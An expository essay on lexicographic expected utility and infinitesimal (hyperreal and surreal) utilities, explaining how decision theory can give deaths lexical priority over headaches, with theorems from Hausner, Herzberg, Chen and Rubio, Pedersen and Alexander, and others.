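Lexicographic expected utility is a general theory of risky choice that gives each outcome a list of real numbers instead of a single utility. The list has one entry for each rank of wrongdoing, with the gravest rank first. The usual expected utility formula applies to each entry separately, so each entry in a lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of the matching entries for its outcomes. The lottery with the higher first entry is preferred. The second entries matter only if the first are equal, the third only if the first two are equal, and so on.

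### Death first, headaches second

Let an outcome without violations have utility (0, 0), a headache (0, −1) and a death (−1, 0). Then n headaches have utility (0, −n), which is better than (−1, 0) for every n because its first entry, 0, is greater than −1. Two deaths (−2, 0) are worse than one, and a death with a headache (−1, −1) is worse than a death alone.

Smith's doctor can now choose correctly. The riskiest drug has an expected utility of 0.8 × (0, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) = (−0.2, 0). The middle drug has (−0.01, 0), the safest has (−0.00000001, 0), and withholding treatment has (−1, 0). The safest drug comes first and no treatment comes last. Lists also settle the other choices that tied when a death had a utility of −∞:

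| Choice | Expected utilities | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| One death or a million | (−1, 0) or (−1,000,000, 0) | One death |
| A one-in-a-billion risk of a death, with no headaches or ten thousand | (−0.000000001, 0) or (−0.000000001, −10,000) | No headaches |
| A 1% risk of a death, with headaches for a tenth or nine tenths of survivors | (−0.01, −0.099) or (−0.01, −0.891) | Headaches for a tenth |

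Bartha's ratios also produced a tie in the last of these cases.

With these utilities, the first entry is minus the expected number of deaths, so a certain death is as bad as an even chance of two deaths or none. Someone who disagrees can add a tie-breaker. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes a gambler who wants the highest expected winnings and, among gambles with equal expected winnings, the smallest variance. Entries of x and −x² for winnings of x produce this ranking, because when two gambles have the same average, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller average square. Similarly, if *a* deaths and *b* headaches have utility (−a, −a², −b), a certain death has expected utility (−1, −1, 0) and the even chance has (−1, −2, 0). The certain death then ranks higher, however many headaches are added to either option.

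Economists have used such lists outside ethics. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives an example, based on work by John Chipman, in which the first entry is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for everything else, and the second depends on wealth. An investor with these utilities minimises the chance of bankruptcy and considers expected wealth only when two investments are equally likely to bankrupt them.

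### Independence holds and continuity fails

Rankings by lists are complete, because two lists are either identical or differ first at some particular entry. They are transitive for the same reason that dictionary order is. To check independence, mix lotteries A and B with a third lottery C and subtract:

EU(pA + (1 − p)C) − EU(pB + (1 − p)C) = p × [EU(A) − EU(B)].

Subtracting one mixture's list from the other cancels C and leaves p times the difference between A and B. Multiplying a list by a positive p changes neither which entry is the first non-zero one nor its sign, so the mixtures rank in the same order as A and B. A penalty of −∞ blocks the cancellation because (−∞) − (−∞) is undefined.

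Continuity fails here just as it did for the person who would accept no risk of a death to spare someone a headache. A gamble that leads to no violations with probability p, and to a death otherwise, has expected utility (−(1 − p), 0). This is below the headache's (0, −1) for every p less than 1 and above it when p is 1.

This problem does not arise within a single rank. One headache is exactly as good as an even chance of two headaches or none. But even when three outcomes all differ in deaths, there may still be no gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good as the middle one. Compare one death with five headaches, (−1, −5), to gambles between no violations and two deaths. The even gamble has utility (−1, 0), which is better, and any gamble with a higher chance of two deaths is worse.

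Some authors use a weaker form of continuity, which requires only that some gamble between the best and worst options be better than the middle option and that another be worse. The death with five headaches meets this condition and the single headache doesn't. But a whole ranking that satisfies the other three axioms satisfies either both forms of continuity or neither.

### Hausner's theorem

Ranking by lists therefore satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved the converse, that every ranking of lotteries satisfying these three axioms is a ranking by lists. Blume and colleagues state that, for a finite number n ≥ 2 of outcomes, a ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, uₖ, with k ≤ n − 1, such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) is at least as high as EU(B) in lexicographic order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem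 is the case in which the list needs only one entry.

The theorem greatly narrows the search for a workable penalty. If a theorist gives up only continuity, their ranking of lotteries will always match a ranking by lists, even if they use a more exotic kind of number.

Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof, which is easiest to follow with three outcomes: no violations, a headache and a death. Each lottery over these outcomes is a point on a plane, with the chance of a death and the chance of a headache as its coordinates. A change from one lottery to another is an arrow from the first point to the second.

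The proof first shows that an arrow which is an improvement from one starting point is an improvement from every other. Suppose P is better than Q, and the arrow from Q′ to P′ is the same as the arrow from Q to P. Then an even mixture of P and Q′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of P′ and Q. By independence, mixing both P and Q with Q′ preserves their order, so

½P′ + ½Q = ½P + ½Q′ ≻ ½Q + ½Q′.

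Both ends of this line contain Q in the same proportion. Independence allows one to remove it, which leaves P′ ≻ Q′.

Making two improvements in a row is itself an improvement, and making no change is not. A standard result in geometry then implies that we can draw a straight line through the zero arrow so that all improving arrows lie on the same side of it or on the line itself. In this example, the line consists of the changes that leave the chance of a death unchanged, and every arrow on the good side reduces that chance. This gives the first utility function, which counts deaths. Arrows on the line are improvements if they reduce the chance of a headache. Dividing the line in the same way gives the second utility function, which counts headaches.

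With n outcomes, the lotteries fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, because the other probabilities determine the last one. Each division leaves a space with at least one fewer dimension, so the process ends after at most n − 1 rounds. If continuity holds, the agent is indifferent to every change that the first division leaves undecided, so one round is enough.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) instead derives the hierarchy from the gaps between options. All but one of Hausner's axioms sort these gaps into classes, which account for the levels of the list. In the running example, the gap between one headache and two is in the same class as the gap between one headache and a thousand, while the gap between no violations and a death is in a higher class.

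An ordinary utility function is unique except for its unit and zero point. Lists allow more freedom. Each entry can have its own unit and zero point, and one can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For pairs, the permitted changes are

u₁′ = a·u₁ + b and u₂′ = c·u₂ + d·u₁ + e,

where a and c are positive and b, d and e are any real numbers. If d is 1,000 and the units stay the same, a death changes from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1,000), yet no ranking changes. The second entry matters only when two options have the same expected number of deaths, and in that case both receive the same addition. The second entry for a death therefore says nothing about how many headaches a death is worth, and no such exchange rate exists. Adding headaches to the first entry is not allowed, because enough of them would then outweigh a death.

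### How many entries?

A larger set of outcomes permits more entries in the list but doesn't always require them. For example, there are infinitely many possible records of deaths and headaches, but two entries are enough for all of them.

Some rankings over infinitely many outcomes need infinitely many entries. Suppose each wrong in an endless series is infinitely less bad than the one before, starting with a death, a lost limb and a broken leg. Each wrong needs its own entry, so the list never ends. If each wrong is instead infinitely worse than the one before, there is no gravest wrong and so no first entry. Any two lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes can still be compared, because they involve only finitely many wrongs, and the gravest one on which they differ decides the comparison.

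Blume and colleagues refer to Hausner and Wendel's *Ordered vector spaces* (1952) for the mathematics of the infinite case. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's theorem with a finite number of entries and no limit on the number of outcomes. The endless series of wrongs is a counterexample to that version.

Nakamura points out that Hausner's method generally doesn't show how many entries a ranking needs. Fishburn later found a constructive way to derive finite lists, but it relied on an axiom that isn't stated directly in terms of preferences. Nakamura supplies an axiom that is. Roughly, a ranking needs at most n entries if no chain of gaps, each infinitely smaller than the one before, has more than n gaps. In the running example, the gap between no violations and a death is infinitely larger than the gap between a death and a death with a headache.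 No gap is infinitely smaller than the second, so the chain stops at two gaps.

### Why one real number is not enough

When outcomes are certain, a single real number can replace each list, if the numbers don't have to be averaged. For example, a record of *a* deaths and *b* headaches could have the number −a − b/(b + 1). The headaches always subtract less than 1, so an extra death lowers the number by more than any quantity of headaches could.

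When outcomes are risky, no scale can represent this ranking. For each probability x from 0 up to but not including 1, consider two lotteries. Both lead to a death with probability x, and otherwise the first leads to no violations and the second to a headache. The first is better, so its number must be higher, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different values of x cannot overlap, because both lotteries with the lower risk of death rank above both lotteries with the higher risk.

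Every interval on the real line contains a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so each x would have a fraction of its own. One can arrange all the fractions in an infinite sequence, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that one can't do this for the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions for every x to have its own, so even an ordinal utility scale can't exist.

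For any finite set of options, however, a single number is enough, because ranking the options by M·u₁ + u₂ gives the same order as ranking them by the pair (u₁, u₂) if M is large enough. Suppose a fourth drug carries no risk of death but always causes a headache. To rank it above the safest of Smith's drugs, which has a 1 in 100 million risk, M must be greater than 100 million. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler, single-number rewards may be adequate where the situation is known and fixed. But whoever picks M must already know the smallest difference in risk that will ever matter, and lists make this unnecessary.

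### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem leaves the number of entries open. Shakerinava and colleagues, who have safety requirements for AI systems in mind, identify a simple condition under which it is exactly two. They single out one unsafe outcome, X, and call every outcome that isn't exactly as bad as X safe. Their Safety First axiom makes X infinitely bad. For all lotteries A and B over safe outcomes, and every ε > 0,

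B ≻ εX + (1 − ε)A.

However bad B is and however good A is, adding any chance of X to A makes it worse than B.

They also assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, continuity for lotteries over safe outcomes, and at least two safe outcomes that are not equally good. They prove that a ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it can be represented by lists that give each safe outcome the utility (0, v), where v is an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and give X the utility (−1, 0).

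The main step in the proof shows that the option with the higher chance of safety is always better. Suppose the first option carries a 1% risk of X and the second a 3% risk. By independence, one can remove the 1% chance of X that they share. The first option is then a safe lottery, while the second still has some chance of X, so the first is better by Safety First. If the two risks are equal, the same step removes X from both options, and v ranks the safe lotteries that remain.

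A lottery that avoids X with probability α, and then leads to the safe lottery A, therefore has the expected utility (−(1 − α), α·v(A)). The first entry is minus the probability of X. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, but their formula multiplies that utility by α. This does not change the ranking, because the second entry matters only when comparing options with the same α.

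An illustration in the same work compares this with two other ways of handling risk. An agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses an unsafe region. If the agent minimises path length plus a finite penalty for the part inside the region, it takes a short cut through. If it puts safety first and length second, it goes around. With a fixed upper limit on risk, it may take either path, depending on the limit.

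Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved a similar theorem for any finite number of levels of infinitely good outcomes. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to the ordinary outcomes and adds an entry for each infinitely good one. The axioms keep their form when one swaps "better" and "worse", so the theorem also covers penalties. With one infinitely bad outcome, it gives the pairs just described. With two, such as fraud and murder in Bartha's example, where murder is infinitely worse, it gives lists of three. Herzberg's examples include military strategy, where one should risk nearly everything to win a war and risk all supplies to conserve manpower.

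These theorems fit the running example less well than they seem to. If X is a death, two deaths must either be exactly as bad as one or count as a separate outcome. If they are exactly as bad, a surgeon who has lost one patient in a disaster has no reason to save the next. If two deaths are instead treated as the infinitely bad outcome and one death as safe, Safety First makes any chance of two deaths worse than the certainty of one. The pairs (−a, −b) avoid both results. They fall under Hausner's general theorem, which doesn't require grave outcomes to be either equally bad or infinitely far apart.

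### Rankings with gaps

Completeness can also be dropped. Someone might give deaths priority over all minor ailments but have no fixed rate at which to exchange headaches for stomach aches. For such people, Herzberg's version of the theorem provides one list-valued utility function that assigns a higher list to a better lottery and the same list to equally good lotteries. The function also ranks lotteries that the person finds incomparable, so one can't tell from it which lotteries those are.

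A family of functions can represent a ranking with gaps, if the ranking meets some further conditions. A is then at least as good as B exactly when every function in the family ranks A at least as high as B. For the minor ailments, each function could put deaths first and count a stomach ache as t headaches in the second entry, with one function for every t between ½ and 2. One headache and one stomach ache are then incomparable. Every function ranks three headaches as worse than one stomach ache, and any number of either ailment as better than a death.

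### Is continuity a demand of rationality?

Lists of utilities violate only the continuity axiom, so a critic who calls them incoherent has to show that rational people must obey it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who wouldn't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second bar. Hardly anyone lives like this, as the example of the $10 bill across the street suggests, but that doesn't show that doing so is irrational.

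A money-pump argument tries to show that violating an axiom is irrational by describing trades that leave the violator poorer with nothing in return. The circular trades that exploit intransitive preferences are a simple example. In the stronger versions, the victims are otherwise rational and know from the start which offers are coming. Gustafsson defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

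In the running example, someone prefers no violations to a headache, and prefers the headache to any gamble that might cause a death. If they prefer no violations to the headache by any margin, they would pay some sum, say $1, to avoid the headache. Having no violations and $1 less is then better than the headache, and so better than any gamble that might cause a death. Suppose they hold a gamble that leads to a death with a probability of one in a trillion and otherwise to no violations. They will pay $1 to exchange it for no violations, and they would pay the same $1 if the probability were one in a trillion trillion or even smaller. An exploiter can therefore collect a fixed sum for a change that is almost certain to make no difference.

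A mirror-image argument about improbable benefits also applies to lexical priority. If a death is otherwise certain, someone who ranks by lists would accept a headache for any chance of preventing the death, however small.

Gustafsson concedes that the principle behind these arguments may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps. In an ordinary pump, the victims end up with what they started with, minus some money. Here the $1 buys a lower chance of a death, which on a lexical view is worth any amount of money. Gustafsson acknowledges in a note that infinite differences in preference might justify such payments, and finds the argument compelling for people who have no rationally permitted differences of that kind. Believers in lexical priority think they do have such a difference, so the argument works against them only if someone first shows that infinite differences are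 irrational, which is the point in dispute.

No one is likely to find a proper money pump for continuity. Gustafsson discusses a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which compares the chances of the worst outcome first, then those of the next worst, and so on. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, and nobody can pump a person who follows it into a sure loss. The same reasoning applies to lists in general when the number of choices is finite. Independence ensures that the plan that is best at the start stays best at each later stage, so people who think ahead can carry it out and never pay for something that another available plan would have given them for free.

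In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond reaches a similar division between the axioms, starting from requirements on how people act in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. People must have some way of acting in every finite tree, must act the same way at a given point whether or not the tree includes earlier stages, and must choose according to the consequences available. These requirements imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. They don't imply continuity, which Hammond has to add to get ordinary expected utility.

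Blume and colleagues report the view, which they trace to Marcel Richter, that theorists may have assumed continuity for reasons "more of mathematical convenience than behavioral validity". The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* suggests reading the standard theory as covering only preferences strong enough to matter in a given context. If two options come out equal, the person wouldn't give up any chance of the important things for the difference between them. On this reading, someone who ranks by lists can still use ordinary expected utility when lives are at stake, treating options that differ only in headaches as ties, and can turn to the second entry when the first entries are equal.

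No finite number of choices could show that a person violates continuity. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million risk of a death to prevent a headache may think a death is more than a million times as bad. If they also refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk, a larger finite penalty would explain that too. People who hold lexical priority and people who assign an enormous finite penalty agree about every risk above some level, and disagree only about risks too small for anyone to have tested them on.

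## Hyperreal and surreal penalties

Lists of utilities give deaths priority over headaches, but one can't multiply or divide lists as one can numbers, and no scale of real numbers can replace them when outcomes are risky. A number system with infinitesimals can replace them, and the best-known such systems are the hyperreal and surreal numbers. Suppose a death has a utility of −1 and a headache has a utility of −ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. Since ε is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, the total for n headaches, −nε, is always greater than −1.

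### Hyperreal numbers

The logician Abraham Robinson introduced the hyperreals in the 1960s. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, constructs them from infinite sequences of real numbers. A real number r becomes the constant sequence (r, r, r, …), and one adds and multiplies sequences position by position.

Comparing them is harder. The sequence (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is larger than (0, 1, 0, 1, …) at the odd positions and smaller at the even ones, so something must determine which positions count. This is the job of an ultrafilter, a consistent choice of which sets of positions are "large". It must obey four rules:

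- For any set of positions, either that set or its complement is large, but not both.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- No finite set is large.

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, and one hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence has the greater terms on a large set of positions. If the odd positions form a large set, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) represents 1 and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) represents 0.

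The sequence (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) is an infinitesimal. Every entry is above zero, but for any positive real number r, all but finitely many entries are below r. The sequence (1, 2, 3, 4, …) is infinite because all but finitely many of its entries are above any given real number. Multiplying the two gives (1, 1, 1, …), so each is the reciprocal of the other. Halving the infinite sequence gives (½, 1, 1½, 2, …), which is smaller than the original, and adding 1 to the original gives something larger, whereas halving ∞ or adding 1 to it leaves it unchanged.

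Hyperreals obey the same laws of arithmetic as real numbers. This follows from the transfer principle, which is roughly that any statement that refers only to individual numbers, not to sets of numbers, holds for the hyperreals if it holds for the reals. For example, every positive hyperreal has a square root.

If ε is the sequence (1, ½, ⅓, …), then at position n a headache is one nth as bad as a death. A thousand headaches are therefore worse than a death at the first 999 positions, equally bad at the thousandth, and less bad at every later one. The hyperreal ranking is the ranking that finite penalties eventually give as the weight on deaths increases.

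Hammond thinks the full set of hyperreals is too strange for decision theory. Suppose we sort the positions into a million classes, each containing every millionth position. Exactly one class must count as large, although it contains only one position in a million and nothing distinguishes it from the others. The proof that an ultrafilter exists relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't construct one. Hammond prefers a smaller system that contains only the real numbers, one infinitesimal ε and whatever ordinary arithmetic can make from them. Its members are ratios of polynomials in ε, and a ratio counts as positive if its value is positive when ε is replaced by any small enough positive real number.

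The ranking of finite records of deaths and headaches doesn't depend on the ultrafilter, because the comparison between any two such records has the same result from some position onwards. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that one can avoid the axiom of choice by treating two sequences as the same number if they agree from some position onwards. Some sequences, such as the alternating pair above, are then incomparable, but the utilities needed for the ranking can all be compared.

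### Surreal numbers

John Conway's surreal numbers need no ultrafilter. As Conway's construction is set out by Chen and Rubio, each number has the form {L | R}, where L and R are sets of numbers from earlier stages and every member of L is less than every member of R. The new number falls between them. With both sets empty, { | } is 0. The next stage gives {0 | } = 1 and { | 0} = −1, and later stages give 2, ½ and so on. After all the finite stages come

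ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | } and 1/ω = {0 | 1, ½, ¼, …}.

The surreal numbers include the ordinal ω as well as infinitesimals. Any surreal number can be subtracted from any other, so ω − ω is 0. Suppose a surgeon's operation saves the patient nine times out of ten and otherwise kills them. If saving a life has utility ∞ and causing a death has utility −∞, the operation has no expected utility. If the utilities are ω and −ω instead, its expected utility is 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω.

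Valuing a death at −ω and a headache at −1 gives the same ranking as valuing them at −1 and −1/ω, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states of the world because the mathematics of infinite surreal sums is still being developed.

### From pairs to single numbers

The pair (x, y) corresponds to the number x + yε. A record of *a* deaths and *b* headaches has the utility (−a, −b), which becomes −a − bε.

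This map preserves order. Suppose x is less than x′. Then x′ − x is a positive real number, while (y − y′)ε is at most infinitesimal, so x + yε is less than x′ + y′ε whatever y and y′ are. If x equals x′, the number with the larger y is larger. The map also preserves averages, because

p(x + yε) + (1 − p)(x′ + y′ε) = [px + (1 − p)x′] + [py + (1 − p)y′]ε.

Averaging the pairs and then converting the result therefore gives the same number as converting the pairs first and then averaging. So with ordinary probabilities, hyperreal and surreal penalties rank acts the same way two-entry lists do and satisfy the same three axioms. Continuity fails because a gamble between no violations and a death would be as bad as a headache only if the risk of death were exactly ε, and no real number equals ε.

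Herzberg uses a map of this kind to convert the theorem about several levels of infinitely good outcomes from lists to hyperreals. The levels have utilities I, I², I³ and so on, where I is any infinite hyperreal.

The earlier argument against a single real-valued scale compared two lotteries with the same risk of death x, only one of which gives survivors a headache, and it relied on a fraction lying between their values. The values are now −x without the headache and −x − (1 − x)ε with it. These are infinitely close together, so no fraction has to lie between them.

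Adding ranks is also easier with infinitesimals than with ordinals, because ranking broken legs between headaches and deaths doesn't require a larger penalty for a death. If a death has a utility of −1 and a headache has a utility of −ε, a broken leg can have a utility of −√ε, which is infinitesimal compared with a death and infinitely worse than a headache.

### Coherent preferences and power series

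In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove that such numbers are enough to represent any complete and coherent set of preferences. They consider gambles that pay a real amount in each possible state. Someone who finds f at least as good as g is committed to exchanging g for f. Preferences are incoherent if some finite combination of these exchanges leaves the person no better off in any state, even though they strictly preferred what they received in at least one exchange. Preferences are also incoherent if some finite combination makes the person worse off by a chosen standard, such as losing at least some fixed amount in every state.

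The ranking produced by a penalty of −∞ fails a test of this kind. Someone with that ranking strictly prefers to exchange a day with ten thousand headaches for a day with none. They are also willing to exchange a death without headaches for a death with ten thousand, because both score −∞. If they make both exchanges, the total harms are the same as before, even though they strictly preferred to make the first exchange.

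The theorem applies to complete preferences over a set of gambles that includes every constant payoff and every gamble formed by adding or rescaling others in the set. These preferences are coherent if and only if there is an ordered field containing the real numbers, and an expectation function E with values in that field, such that gamble f is at least as good as gamble g exactly when E(f) ≥ E(g). An ordered field is a number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and comparing. The theorem extends Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability, which required every gamble to have a real-valued price, and allows infinitesimals by dropping that requirement.

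Pedersen and Alexander build the field from power series, which are sums such as −2 + 5ε − 3ε². A series is positive if its first non-zero coefficient is positive. Two series are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first coefficient where they differ. Multiplication adds exponents, as with ordinary powers. Exponents can be fractional or negative, and negative exponents give infinite numbers. The only restriction is that the exponents with non-zero coefficients must form a well-ordered set, which ensures that every series has a first term.

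The proof sorts values by order of magnitude. Two values have the same order of magnitude if some whole-number multiple of each exceeds the other. Each order of magnitude is assigned its own power of ε, and a theorem of Hans Hahn then allows each value to be written as a series in these powers. If there is only one order of magnitude, every value is a real number.

Power series can also represent the endless hierarchies of wrongs that need infinitely long lists. If each wrong is infinitely less bad than the one before, their utilities can be −1, −ε, −ε² and so on. If each is infinitely worse, they can be −1, −ε⁻¹, −ε⁻² and so on.

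The coefficients of a series are in effect the entries of a list, much as in Hausner's theorem. A field adds multiplication, which makes infinitesimal probabilities possible.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, gives a simple reason to want infinitesimal probabilities. A friend offers you a bet in which you pay $1,000 if a fair die lands on its edge, and nothing happens otherwise. Standard theory gives this outcome a probability of zero, so you should be indifferent to the bet even though you have nothing to gain from it. If the probability is a positive infinitesimal, the bet has an infinitesimally negative expected value and you should refuse it.

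Game theorists also use infinitesimal probabilities to work out what a player should believe after an opponent makes a move that would otherwise have a probability of zero. The usual formula for updating beliefs divides by the move's probability, which is allowed if that probability is infinitesimal but not if it is zero. Hammond developed infinitesimal probabilities for this purpose while keeping utilities real, and *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) still uses them.

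Infinitesimal probabilities cause trouble for lexical priority. Suppose a death has utility −1 and a headache has utility −ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. An act with probability ε of causing a death then has expected utility ε × (−1) = −ε, the same as a headache. A risk of 2ε is as bad as two headaches, and a risk of ε² is less bad than one. A certain death is still worse than any finite number of headaches, but some risks of death are now worth taking to prevent a headache, so the two levels can again be traded off against each other.

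Lists can rule out this trade. If their entries can be hyperreal, a risk of ε has the expected utility (−ε, 0), which is still worse than a headache, at (0, −1), because its first entry is lower. All ordinary risks therefore have the same ranking whether we use pairs or single numbers, but infinitesimal risks don't.

Single numbers preserve full lexical priority only if the badness of a headache is infinitely small compared with every positive probability in use. If the probabilities are real, any infinitesimal will do. If they come from Hammond's smaller system, with ε = 1/ω, a headache could be valued at −1/ω^ω, because 1/ω^ω is infinitely smaller than every power of ε. But if utilities and probabilities come from the same field, no value works, because any infinitesimal δ that measures the badness of a headache is also a possible probability of death.

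Which actual risks might be infinitesimal is hard to tell. *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games* (2009) points out that frequencies can't distinguish two probabilities that differ by an infinitesimal, so no accident record could show that a risk is infinitesimal rather than zero. People use accident records to estimate the risk of killing someone on a short drive, and that risk is a real number. Infinitesimal probabilities therefore don't make it acceptable to drive to the shop for a friend's painkillers.

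### Continuity with surreal probabilities

Surreal probabilities make trade-offs possible again, and they also restore continuity. Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for finitely many outcomes in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal. Completeness and transitivity are unchanged, and independence now applies to surreal probabilities as well. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the new continuity axiom requires some surreal probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. A ranking meets these conditions if and only if it maximises surreal expected utility.

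Given the utilities, one can calculate p directly:

p = [U(B) − U(C)] / [U(A) − U(C)].

For no violations, a headache and a death, this gives (−ε + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1 − ε. So a gamble that causes a death with probability ε, and otherwise no violations, is exactly as good as a headache. Chen and Rubio prove the other direction of the theorem by the classical method, using p itself as the utility of B on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best).

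All four axioms now hold in an extended form for some people who give deaths lexical priority, but not for all of them. Someone who would not accept even an infinitesimal risk of a death to spare a person a headache violates the new axiom too.

Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limitation in a footnote. In their example, Theresa is choosing between two gods, each offering an afterlife worth ω. She gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no sum of money could persuade her to follow Ra. But if her probabilities differed by only 1/ω, the advantage would be (1/ω) × ω = 1, and a bribe worth 2 would be enough. They reply that finite utilities do no better, because a large enough bribe would then work even with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

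### Mixed strategies and Pascal's Wager

Chen and Rubio answer Hájek's objection about mixed strategies by replacing ∞ with ω. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is then worse than wagering outright, because half of ω is less than ω. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, calculates the difference. Let salvation be worth an infinite hyperreal I, let p be the probability that God exists, and let q be the probability that a mixed strategy ends in wagering for God. With f₁, f₂ and f₃ as in Hájek's version of the Wager, wagering outright is better by

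(1 − q) × [p(I − f₁) + (1 − p)(f₂ − f₃)].

If p is a positive real number and q is a real number below 1, the term containing I is infinite and every other term is finite, so wagering outright is infinitely better.

The same reply works for penalties. If a harmless act scores 0 and certain killing scores −1, a coin toss between them scores −½. If every available act carries some real risk of a death, the acts no longer tie as they did at −∞. Shooting someone scores close to −1 and reading in bed scores close to 0.

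Herzberg's result requires that p not be infinitesimal. If p is 1/I, the term p(I − f₁) is about 1, and an ordinary drawback of living religiously can outweigh it. Chen and Rubio have a similar example with several gods. Zeus has a probability of 0.5 and offers his followers an infinite reward. Apollo offers atheists a reward that is infinitely larger. If Apollo's probability is 0.1, atheism is the best choice. If it is one divided by the size of Apollo's reward, that reward adds only 1 to the expected utility of atheism, and following Zeus is best. They conclude that the Wager is coherent but can't persuade people independently of the evidence, because the best choice depends on how likely each god is.

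### Axioms for hyperreal utility

Herzberg answers McClennen's objection to infinite rewards with a hyperreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which gives a new justification for maximising expected utility. The theorem's axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence for hyperreal probabilities, and a continuity axiom that permits infinitesimal adjustments to the probabilities. Herzberg suggests applying the theorem beyond Pascal's Wager, including to cases with intolerable outcomes and cases where Kantian and utilitarian reasoning both have some force.

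The proof applies the transfer principle to the classical theorem, so the ranking must also be "internal", which roughly means that one can define it using hyperreal versions of ordinary functions and relations. A ranking that ignores all infinitesimal differences in expected utility isn't internal, because one can't define "infinitesimal" this way. Chen and Rubio don't need this condition, since they repeat the classical proof inside the surreals.

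Herzberg also offers a simpler set of utilities for readers who agree with Hájek that, for Pascal, nothing could improve on salvation. It contains the real numbers and a value qI for each q above 0 and up to 1. Half of I is less than I, but adding a real number to any qI leaves it unchanged. A negative version would rank the three drugs correctly, but it would make a death with a headache no worse than a death alone, and it would violate independence for the same reason −∞ does.

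In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann deliberately gives up independence. He thinks a rational person may be indifferent between two lotteries with the same chance of a holiday in Hawaii, even if one also gives the losers a free magazine. In his theory, utilities can be hyperreal, but one counts as greater than another only if the difference is more than infinitesimal relative to the larger. Hyperreal utilities therefore preserve independence only if every difference counts, including infinitesimal ones.

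Leonard Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. Molnar identifies the sixth of its seven axioms as the obstacle to lexical priority. Suppose act f is better than act g, and x is any outcome, however bad. Under this axiom, one must be able to divide the possible states of the world into finitely many events so that replacing the result of either act with x in any single event does not reverse the preference. If f yields a penny, g yields nothing and x is death, one must be willing to risk one's life for a penny at some finite odds.

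Molnar replaces "finitely many" with "countably many", so that a person may demand infinite odds, and states that the revised axioms yield hyperreal probabilities and utilities. Transferring Savage's theorem to the hyperreals turns finite divisions into ones with N parts, where N can be an infinite hyperreal whole number. The proof has a gap because Molnar treats these divisions as countable, but they are uncountable when N is infinite. Rounding rN up then gives a different part number for each real number r between 0 and 1, so there are at least as many parts as real numbers in that range. The example still shows which of Savage's axioms a believer in lexical priority has to reject.

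### Which infinitesimal?

Nothing so far determines how large ε is. With ordinary probabilities and finitely many violations, a headache could just as well have a utility of −ε², −√ε or −7ε, because the proof that the map preserves order works for any positive infinitesimal. Rizza notes that there are uncountably many to choose from. We can't tell from someone's preferences which one is right, since every choice gives the same ranking.

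Hájek made a similar complaint about assigning salvation a particular infinite value. Herzberg replies that all utility functions are arbitrary in this way, because one can always change the unit and the zero point. This reply doesn't cover the headache, because assigning 0 to no violations and −1 to a death fixes the unit and zero point, and changing a headache from −ε to −ε² alters neither. A person's attitudes to gambles would then determine the headache's value exactly in standard theory, and they also do in Herzberg's theorem, but only because the person must also rank gambles with infinitesimal probabilities.

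Two people who value a headache at −ε and −ε² therefore disagree about such gambles, and both may disagree with someone who uses lists:

| Probability of a death | Headache at −ε | Headache at −ε² | List with hyperreal entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | Worse than any finite number of headaches | Worse than any finite number of headaches | Worse than any finite number of headaches |
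| ε | As bad as one headache | Worse than any finite number of headaches | Worse than any finite number of headaches |
| ε² | Less bad than one headache | As bad as one headache | Worse than any finite number of headaches |

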